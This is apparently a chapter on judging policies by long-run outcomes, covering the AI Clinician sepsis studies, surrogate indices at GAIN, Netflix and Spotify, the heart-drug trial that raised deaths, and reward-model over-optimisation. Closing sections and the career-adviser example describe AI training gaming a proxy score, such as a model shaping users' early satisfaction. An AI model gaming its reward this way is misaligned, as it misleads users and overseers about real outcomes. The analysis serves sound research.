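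The AI Clinician study tried to avoid losing so much data by evaluating a randomised version of its policy, which followed the recommendation 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining actions. This keeps every weight above zero. But if the 1% is divided equally among 24 actions, each disagreement still makes p more than 2,000 times smaller than an agreement does. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy several times would usually get almost no weight.

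The low death rate among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence that a learned policy works. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, and found the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got the same U-shaped graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most doses are small and the sickest patients get the large ones, so a large gap under almost any policy is a sign of severe illness.

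A company could record everything its own AI saw and the exact probability of each action, whereas researchers using hospital records have to estimate the doctors' probabilities. This would remove much of the confounding, but it would not prevent the loss of data. An AI running a shop makes thousands of decisions. Even if a new policy agreed with the recorded AI on 99.9% of decisions, fewer than 1% of records would match it across all 5,000 decisions.

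### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original paper, giving no drugs scored higher than what the doctors had done. They argued that the evaluation ignored hard cases. When a very sick patient died despite good treatment, the death counted against the doctors but hardly counted against an AI that would have done something different.

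They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It scored well, but for one patient it recommended neither treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the example came from a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They were right that it can't show what the AI Clinician would have recommended. They also stressed that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

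Their answer to the no-drug result is less convincing. They agreed that the no-drug score is misleading because it comes from the healthiest patients, but said the AI Clinician can't be benefiting in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that it hasn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but the patients who happened to match its advice may have been unusually healthy in some other way. An evaluation that can rank no treatment above the doctors' treatment isn't good evidence that the AI Clinician is better than the doctors.

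Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their simulator predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, very close to the actual 22.5%. But they had built the simulator from records of that policy, so the match is little evidence of how well it predicts the effects of different treatment.

Critics also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record may then show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, which could teach the AI to give the drug to people who don't need it. Later work supports this concern. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got their best overall results with steps of one or two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used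 a simulated trial to show that policies trained on fixed steps can perform badly when timing is irregular, and that testing them on records divided into the same steps doesn't reveal the problem.

Shorter steps make off-policy evaluation harder, though. A 72-hour record has 18 four-hour steps or 72 one-hour steps. With 95% agreement at each step, about 40% of records would match at all 18 steps, but only 2.5% would match at all 72. Agreement per step would have to rise as the steps got shorter to make up for this.

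Jeter and colleagues also wanted the AI to earn rewards for keeping blood pressure at a safe level. Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as the outcome that matters to patients, noting that treatments can improve short-term measures and still reduce survival.

Survival is an imperfect goal too. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) point out that scoring every death as a failure ignores frail patients who have sepsis at the end of life, for whom comfort may matter more than survival. Doctors' past decisions also affect the outcomes in the records. If doctors conclude that a patient is dying and withhold treatment, the patient's death will seem to confirm their judgement even if it was wrong.

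### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, with a vasopressor called norepinephrine. They may then add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little evidence on when to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, so it had two possible actions instead of 25.

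The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting the drug earlier than doctors did, when patients were receiving less norepinephrine. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's advice (confidence interval 9% to 27%).

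This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, because the question is simpler and the result was similar across three outside databases. But the model's recommendations differed from what doctors did for at least 56% of patients. Even when the model recommended vasopressin at some point and doctors gave it, the hour matched only 14% of the time.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden confounder would have to be linked to both the treatment and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. That isn't very large compared with the example above, where severe patients were four times as likely as mild ones to get the drug. The study adjusted for many measures of severity, but it had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

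The result also depended on some of the researchers' choices. Their reward combined survival with blood pressure and other early measurements. The result was no longer statistically significant either when they gave each part equal weight or when they used two-hour steps. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study, called OVISS, doesn't show that a reinforcement learning model makes such choices better than doctors do. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, although those trials didn't test this model's rule for when to start the drug.

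Researchers still use hospital records to develop treatment policies, but they are more cautious about what the records can support. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a language-model system that chooses from a fixed set of treatments with known probabilities, so that researchers can calculate the weights. The system explains each choice only after making it, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the treatment. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (2026), which uses a sepsis simulation built from the Boston data, states that its scores "are not clinical evidence".

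### What randomised treatment would add

Random assignment would remove the confounding in the first table. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, about 500 severe and 500 mild patients would receive it, and 225 of them would die (22.5%). Of the 1,000 patients who didn't get it, 300 would die (30%). The researchers would find the right answer without knowing who was severely ill, because the coin toss doesn't depend on how ill a patient is or on anything else a doctor might notice.

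The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards such a trial. Its developers first ran it in "shadow mode", showing patient data to off-duty doctors so that its advice couldn't affect anyone's care. DecenTrialz's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* lists a planned size of 15 patients, a start date of March 2022 and an end date of August 2024. The next study, which MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists as not yet recruiting, would put the system at the bedside in four London intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. It would test whether the system works reliably and whether doctors follow its advice. A large randomised trial of whether the system helps patients would come later.

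A trial of vasopressin timing is further along, with the Cleveland Clinic recruiting 300 patients with septic shock, according to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The hospital's computer system randomly assigns each patient to an early or late group. It prompts doctors to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms a minute in the early group, and between 20 and 35 in the late group, according to Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*. The trial tests the idea of starting earlier, but not the reinforcement learning model.

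The trial is mainly meant to find out whether the prompts create a real difference in timing, and it is far too small to settle whether starting earlier saves lives. If 40% of patients die, then by the formula used earlier for comparing shops, two groups of 150 could reliably reveal only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more. A 4-point difference would still be a major medical advance, but detecting it would take about 2,400 patients in each group. Twenty hospitals that each enrolled one patient a week would need more than four and a half years to reach that number.

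All that time would produce only one round of learning. It would show whether one policy was better than another overall, but not which recommendations helped. Testing each of the AI Clinician's 25 actions in each of its 750 states would mean studying 18,750 combinations.

An online shop can test random prices at the risk of losing a few sales, but random treatment in intensive care may kill patients. Doctors can therefore ethically randomise treatment only when they don't know which option is better. The Cleveland trial can do this because both of its dose ranges are reasonable. Doctors could not ethically withhold treatment at random from the sickest patients to fill the gap in the records that misled the learned policies.

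## Predicting long-run effects from early signs in job training and streaming

A government that assigns places on a job-training programme by lottery can compare winners with losers fairly, because random assignment removes confounding, but it may still need nine years to learn how much the programme kept people in work. Economists and technology companies have therefore tried to predict an experiment's late results from its early ones, and in some settings this works well.

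A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome. Cancer trials, for example, often measure whether tumours shrink because survival takes longer to observe. One surrogate rarely captures everything that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method needs data from an experiment too recent to have late outcomes, and older records on other people that include both the same early measurements and the late outcome. The older records don't need to show which treatment anyone received.

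The researchers use the older records to learn how the early measurements predict the late outcome. They then predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment. This prediction is called the surrogate index, and the researchers compare its average for treated people with its average for untreated people.

The simplest version of this prediction takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose that in the older records, each extra point on a maths test is associated with $200 more in yearly adult earnings, and each extra point in reading with $100 more. If an experiment shows that smaller classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on earnings is 3 × $200 + 2 × $100 = $800 a year.

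### Three assumptions

Let W be 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else. Let S be the early measurements, Y the late outcome, and X whatever the researchers knew about each person beforehand. P records whether a person comes from the experiment or the older records. The notation A ⊥ B | C means that once C is known, A gives no further information about B. The method needs three things to be true:

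- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X in the experiment, where S(1) and Y(1) are a person's results with the treatment, and S(0) and Y(0) their results without it. Among people with the same X, those who got the treatment would not have done better or worse anyway. A lottery guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. If two people have the same early measurements and background, knowing which of them got the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome. The treatment must therefore affect the late outcome only through the early measurements.
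- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early measurements predict the same late outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Smaller classes might also make children more confident, which could raise their earnings without affecting their test scores. Researchers can make surrogacy more plausible by measuring more early signs, but they can't check it with the two datasets described above, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

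### An example that works, then fails

Suppose that in the older records, 70% of people with a job at six months also have one at five years, compared with 30% of people without a job at six months. A new training programme raises employment at six months from 40% to 60%.

| Group | Job at six months | Predicted to have a job at five years |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% |
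| Not trained | 40% | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46% |

The predicted effect is 8 percentage points, and the government has it after six months instead of five years.

Now suppose the programme got its early results by pushing people into the first job available, and many of those jobs didn't lead to lasting work. Only 50% of the trained people who had a job at six months still work at five years. The trained group's true employment rate at five years is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%, which is 4 points lower than without training. The six-month data are the same, so the index still predicts a gain of 8 points.

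The prediction can also be too low. If the programme taught skills that took years to become useful, and these raised everyone's chance of having a job at five years by 10 points, whether or not they had one at six months, the true effect would be 18 points.

Surrogacy can also fail even when the programme affects the late outcome only through the early sign. Suppose healthy people are more likely to have a job at both six months and five years, and this accounts for half of the 40-point gap in the older records. Getting someone a job at six months then raises their chance of having one at five years by only 20 points, so the programme's true effect is 4 points instead of 8. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding leads companies to overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate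 Index* (2026) proposes a correction, but such corrections need their own assumptions.

Comparability would fail if the older records came from a stronger economy. In a recession, perhaps only 50% of people with a job at six months would still have one at five years, and the effect would again be 4 points.

### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose late results were already known. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a 1980s California programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, a lottery put 4,405 people into the programme and 1,040 into a comparison group, and researchers followed them for nine years (36 quarters). The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period.

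The economists then set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to estimate them with the index. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. This was a demanding test because Riverside's programme urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties emphasised training more. The people in Riverside also differed from those in the other counties in ethnicity and in how much they had worked before.

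The table compares the index with a simpler estimate, which takes the average effect so far and assumes it will last.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years early. The average effect over those six quarters was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits later faded. The index also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

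The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which were already observed, so only the remaining 30 had to be predicted. For those 30 quarters, the figures in the table imply that the index predicted an average effect of about 5.0 points, close to the true effect of about 5.3.

The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting for the nine-year result. Athey and colleagues put the reduction in standard error at 35%, the same as they would get from a trial about 2.4 times as large. Their detailed results suggest a bigger gain, with a standard error of 0.6 points for the index and 1.0 to 1.2 for the nine-year result. Like the value estimates for shops, the index leaves out later luck, in this case luck after the first six quarters.

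This precision depends on the assumptions being right. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The economists had the late results, so they could test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up well. Among people with similar records over six quarters, being in the programme made a difference of only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Comparability failed the test, although Riverside and the other counties differed by only about 1 point.

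The success also depended on using enough early data. An analyst with only three quarters of data would have predicted 4.2 points, and could not have told from the data that three quarters were too few. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that researchers evaluating a new job-training programme would know to wait for six quarters.

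Results elsewhere have been more mixed. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the actual results of nine long-running randomised trials in developing countries. The surrogate estimates were more precise but tended to be too low. We would expect this if the early measurements missed some of the benefits, like the slow-acting skills in the example.

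### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Online companies can check a predictor far more often than economists can, because they constantly run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 past tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones. They predicted the late outcome, a daily measure of user behaviour averaged over 63 days, from the same measure over the first 14 days. They used a formula learned either from the same users before the test or from a similar test.

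They then compared the conclusions Netflix would have drawn at 14 days and at 63 days about whether each version was significantly better, significantly worse or neither. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because concluding "no effect" every time would have been right for the roughly 79% of versions that had no significant effect at 63 days. The figure may also be slightly too high. The predictions were significant for about 13.5% of versions and the 63-day results for about 21%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5%.

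The results for launch decisions are more useful. If Netflix had launched every version with a significant predicted benefit:

- 79% of its launches would have had a significant benefit at 63 days, and 21% would not.
- It would have launched 65% of the versions that really had a significant benefit at 63 days, and missed 35%.
- It would not have launched any version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

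Netflix could make up for missing a third of the good ideas by testing more ideas. If shorter tests catch 65% of the improvements, it would need about 54% more tests to find the same number, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that Netflix has enough ideas of the same quality. Two years is long enough for 11 successive rounds of 63 days, or 52 rounds of 14 days.

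As in the GAIN test, the late outcome included the early data, which covered 14 of the 63 days. The wait was also only two months, so the study provides little evidence about predicting effects over years.

Netflix has since used its past tests to choose what it measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 of these tests to estimate how much Netflix would have gained if it had used different measures to decide which versions to launch. A new combination of early measurements did better than the one in use, and Netflix adopted it and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

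### Podcasts that people come back to

These studies used predictions to judge changes that people had designed. To train an AI system, a developer would also have to let a policy choose its actions based on the predicted outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an early success with a policy that chose which newspaper subscribers got a discount. The policy performed well when the researchers trained it on predicted revenue over 18 months. When they trained it directly on revenue over the first one to six months, it did not detectably beat the existing policy.

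Spotify, the audio streaming service, has done this on a much larger scale. It used to recommend whichever podcast a user was most likely to try. But people often try a podcast once and never return. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) describe a policy that also predicts a podcast's "stickiness", the number of days in the following 59 on which a new listener will come back to it. The policy recommends the podcast with the highest score:

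score = chance of trying it × (1 + predicted days of return).

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would probably return on 2 days. Counting the first day, the show scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A history podcast has only a 6% chance but would bring the user back on 9 days, so it scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 and gets the recommendation.

Stickiness is a value function, like the one in TD-Gammon. It relies on the surrogacy assumption that a recommendation affects later listening only by getting the user to try the podcast. If that holds, a user who finds a podcast through a banner should return to it as often as a similar user who searched for it. This let Spotify learn stickiness from everyone who had discovered a podcast, however they found it.

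In the first A/B test, users in twelve countries or regions each got one recommendation, and Spotify tracked what they did for 60 days. Both policies would have recommended the same podcast to some users, so Maystre and colleagues looked at the users for whom the recommendations differed. Fewer of them tried the recommended podcast under the new policy, but on average they spent 81% more time listening to it over the 60 days and listened on 32% more days. The stickiness predictions matched the actual results almost perfectly, which supports the surrogacy assumption.

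A second test ran for nine weeks and changed one row of recommendations on the home screen. By the eighth week, users with the new policy were spending 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts overall. This is much smaller than 81% because it covers all their podcast listening, most of which had nothing to do with that row. It is also better evidence, because it shows that the new policy added to people's listening and didn't just move it from one podcast to another. The effect took weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated it.

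Spotify needed the surrogacy assumption because one recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening. Maystre and colleagues tried estimating the effect directly from users' total podcast listening, but couldn't distinguish the old policy from the new one even with 2.56 million recommendations for each. They calculate that the direct approach would need more than 120,000 times as much data. If the surrogacy assumption had been wrong, though, the method's estimate would have been precise but incorrect.

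### Podcasts released last week

Spotify has to wait two months after a podcast's release for the 60-day records that show how well it keeps listeners. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) avoid this wait by predicting the result and updating the prediction every day as listeners come back or don't.

The model starts with data from older podcasts. Suppose new listeners to those podcasts returned on an average of 1 day in the first week and 3.5 days in total, and each extra day in the first week went with 3 extra days in total. If listeners to a new podcast return on an average of 1.4 days in the first week, this pattern predicts 3.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.7 days in total. But with only ten listeners, the 1.4 might be luck, so the model predicts a total between 3.5 and 4.7. It also tracks how uncertain the prediction is.

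The researchers trained the model on 200 podcasts and tested it on 200 later ones. They calculated that with enough listeners, eight days of data account for half of the variation in stickiness between podcasts, and a month accounts for 95%.

The recommendation policy then uses Thompson sampling. For each podcast, it draws a random value from the model's range of plausible values, and it recommends the podcast with the highest draw. A podcast with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is recommended. As more data come in, the range narrows and the policy mostly recommends the podcasts that people return to.

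McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations using real listening records, and compared this policy with three others. One waited 60 days for each full result and had almost no information to guide its recommendations until then. Another judged podcasts only by whether listeners returned the next day. It did about as well as the new policy for a month, then kept recommending a few podcasts that weren't the best. The new policy nearly matched the third, an imaginary policy that received all 60 days of results immediately.

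A follow-up with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits* by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), reports that the method also improved recommendations in a live A/B test, and Spotify now uses it. The researchers also found that the method depends heavily on what the model learned from older podcasts. When they replaced this with uninformative starting values, the policy did no better than one that waited 60 days for every result.

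### What fifteen platforms have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the most recent overview of how well such predictions work, reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft had looked for such reversals among its experiments and found none that were statistically significant. The exceptions tended to involve pricing, aggressive selling in games, and the quality of content. For example, when Facebook relaxed its filters on clickbait, users became more active for a month but less active after two years.

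The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more adverts could more than double between two months and one year.

The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest predictor, the early effect on the same measure. They mostly cared about making the right decision. The simple estimate would have passed that test in the GAIN results for Riverside too, because it correctly showed that the programme helped, even though it was nearly double the true effect. A government that wanted to know whether the programme was worth its cost would have needed the better estimate.

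Sigerson and colleagues are wary of predictors learned from ordinary records, for the same reason as in the health example. People with plenty of free time use an app a lot this week and will probably still use it next year, but getting somebody to use it more this week doesn't give them more free time, so it may not affect whether they use it next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, predictions that relied on ordinary records were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign.

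In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) study 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They found evidence that the surrogacy and comparability assumptions both fail there, so they stopped predicting outcomes for individual users. Instead, they treat each past experiment as one example and learn how its effects over the first 20 days relate to its effect on day 55. To predict a new experiment's day-55 effect, they use only the past experiments with the most similar early effects.

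This would help with the training programme that pushed people into dead-end jobs. If similar programmes had raised employment by 20 points at six months and lowered it by 4 points at five years, the method would predict a loss for the new one. It works without an explanation of why the early gains disappear, as long as they disappear as they did in the similar programmes. Hartog and colleagues found that it predicted day-55 effects at DoorDash better than comparable versions of the surrogate index.

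Learning from experiments can also mislead when a test happens to put some unusually keen users in one group, because that group will look better on both day 7 and day 60. Sigerson and colleagues point out that even if a company shuffled the group labels at random, so that no experiment had any real effect, early "effects" would still predict late ones. One solution is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

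### Why it works for these companies

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users typically run 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year or more. Most end within weeks, but even a small share of longer ones gives a company data to learn from. Most experiments test modest changes, such as reordering recommendations, so a new one usually resembles some of the old ones. The experts at the workshop generally agreed that predictors work well only for experiments like those they were learned from. A predictor learned from changes to notifications could be badly wrong about changes to rankings.

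Spotify also keeps receiving late outcomes, so after 60 days it can compare each prediction with what listeners did and retrain the model. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for a company that only wants to check its predictor.

The company with the AI career adviser could try the same approach by asking users after three months about their pay, their savings and how they like the work, then using the answers to predict how they will be doing after two years. It could start with the records that governments and researchers already hold of many people's careers. But as with the forecasting models, learning about two-year outcomes requires data that are at least two years old, and if AI had changed the job market since then, comparability would fail.

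The adviser could also go wrong in more ways than Spotify's policy, which can only choose from a list of podcasts made by other people. A language model writes its own replies, so training could raise the early sign without improving the outcome, as with the shops that gave away first orders. For instance, the model might tell users to expect a difficult first year so that they still felt good about their decision at three months. One expert at the workshop described how a company could spoil its own early sign. Suppose it finds that people who use its app on day 7 tend to be using it on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people will open the app on day 7, but doing so will no longer predict use on day 60 as it did before.

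## Heart drugs that improved an early sign and raised deaths

In the 1980s, American doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that reduced premature ventricular beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Many patients didn't notice these beats, but they were an early sign of danger, because survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die suddenly. Nobody had shown that reducing the beats saved lives.

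Doctors had better reasons to treat these beats than hindsight suggests. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that the beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, which suggested they were more than a symptom of a badly damaged heart. They also seemed able to set off the fast, chaotic rhythms that cause sudden death. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, and doctors could confirm this with a portable heart monitor.

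The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. The manufacturers marketed them heavily, and their advertisements played down the risk that the drugs could themselves cause arrhythmias. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a 1983 review of trials had already found no evidence that drugs of this kind reduced deaths. Some trials that suggested the drugs were lethal went unreported for commercial reasons.

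### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government sponsored, enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients had started this stage by March 1989, and that a drug suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, whose early sign had improved, went on to the main stage, where researchers randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked or to a placebo.

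Journal Watch gives the final results for encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial's safety board saw the excess deaths in April 1989, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs. The researchers didn't know exactly how the drugs had killed people, but Maloney explains that this kind of drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm.

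An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. Among 20 such patients, a doctor would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and would probably blame any death on the heart attack. By the formula used earlier for comparing shops, the randomised trial needed only about 400 patients in each group to detect a difference this large.

The third drug, moricizine, did no better. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a follow-up trial in patients at higher risk. The researchers stopped this trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

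The number of people the drugs killed outside the trials is less certain. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands a year in the United States at the peak. But the country's death rate from coronary disease fell steadily while sales of the drugs rose and then collapsed, which is evidence against a toll that large. Doctors may have applied the trial's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that they stopped using flecainide in patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial hadn't studied.

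### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

In April 1989, the month the safety board met, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. It requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice's main condition, W ⊥ Y | S, is the surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index, but without the background information X.

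Suppose that 6% of untreated patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. A drug that leaves every patient with few extra beats should cut deaths from 6% to 2%. But if the drug also kills 7% of patients in some other way, about 9% will die. Patients who have few extra beats because of the drug are then in much more danger than patients who have few naturally, so extra beats fail Prentice's test, even though they predict death well in untreated patients.

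Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves an early sign (the surrogate) but makes outcomes worse, even though people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs as its example.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that Tyler VanderWeele, another statistician, proposed for judging the danger. The first is whether the treatment might do harm that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs apparently did. The second is whether something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. If damaged heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats would not repair the muscle, and any side effect could make the drug harmful overall. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the people whose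 outcome depends on it. A drug might suppress harmless extra beats in most patients but provoke more in the few whom they could kill.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a surrogate that passes Prentice's test can mislead. Suppose the risk of death depends only on the number of extra heartbeats per hour, and is 3% at 5 extra beats, 4% at 10 and 30% at 45. Every patient starts at 10. A drug lowers nine in ten patients to 5 and raises the rest to 45. The average falls from 10 to 9, but the death rate rises from 4% to 5.7%.

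As with the surrogate index, researchers can't check Prentice's condition for a new treatment until its late outcomes arrive. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

### Choosing the best of many options

AI training tries an enormous number of behaviours and reinforces those that score highest, so it is much more likely to find behaviours with wrong scores than the heart researchers were when they tested three drugs.

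Suppose a company uses a predictor to score 1,000 options, and each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. If true values and errors follow bell curves of equal width, the scores are √2, or about 1.41, times as spread out as the true values. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring option appears to be 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 standard deviations of true value above average.

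Its true value is lower because the search favours lucky errors as well as good options. For bell curves, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)),

with everything measured from the average. The two variances are equal here, so half of any high score is luck, and the best option is really about 2.3 standard deviations above average. A company that expected 4.6 would be disappointed. Still, it would do better than if it had searched fewer options, and searching more would help further.

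This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve implies. Suppose one option in 1,000 also has a flaw that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score, where a point is one standard deviation of true value. Once the search includes a flawed option, that option wins, and its true value is on average no higher than that of an option picked at random.

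| Options searched | Best score, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value, one in 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Searching 100 options gives a fairly good result, but searching 10,000 gives one about as good as a random pick. A test on a few dozen typical options would probably not reveal the flaw.

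Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes how often the model produces each kind of attempt. If one in 1,000 attempts has the flaw and the model makes eight attempts at each task, a flawed attempt will turn up about once in every 125 tasks. It will get an enormous reward, and training will make attempts like it more common. After enough updates, most of the model's attempts may have the flaw.

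### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in models of human approval. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, then optimised against the smaller models, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n replies and keeping the one those models scored highest.

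The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept going up. For the best of n replies, the true reward followed the formula

true reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the original policy's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

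If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true reward would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimisation produced replies unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

More recent results are less dramatic. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against small reward models. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the improvement in score was not matched by improvement in the true reward. The true reward levelled off but didn't collapse, which they attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

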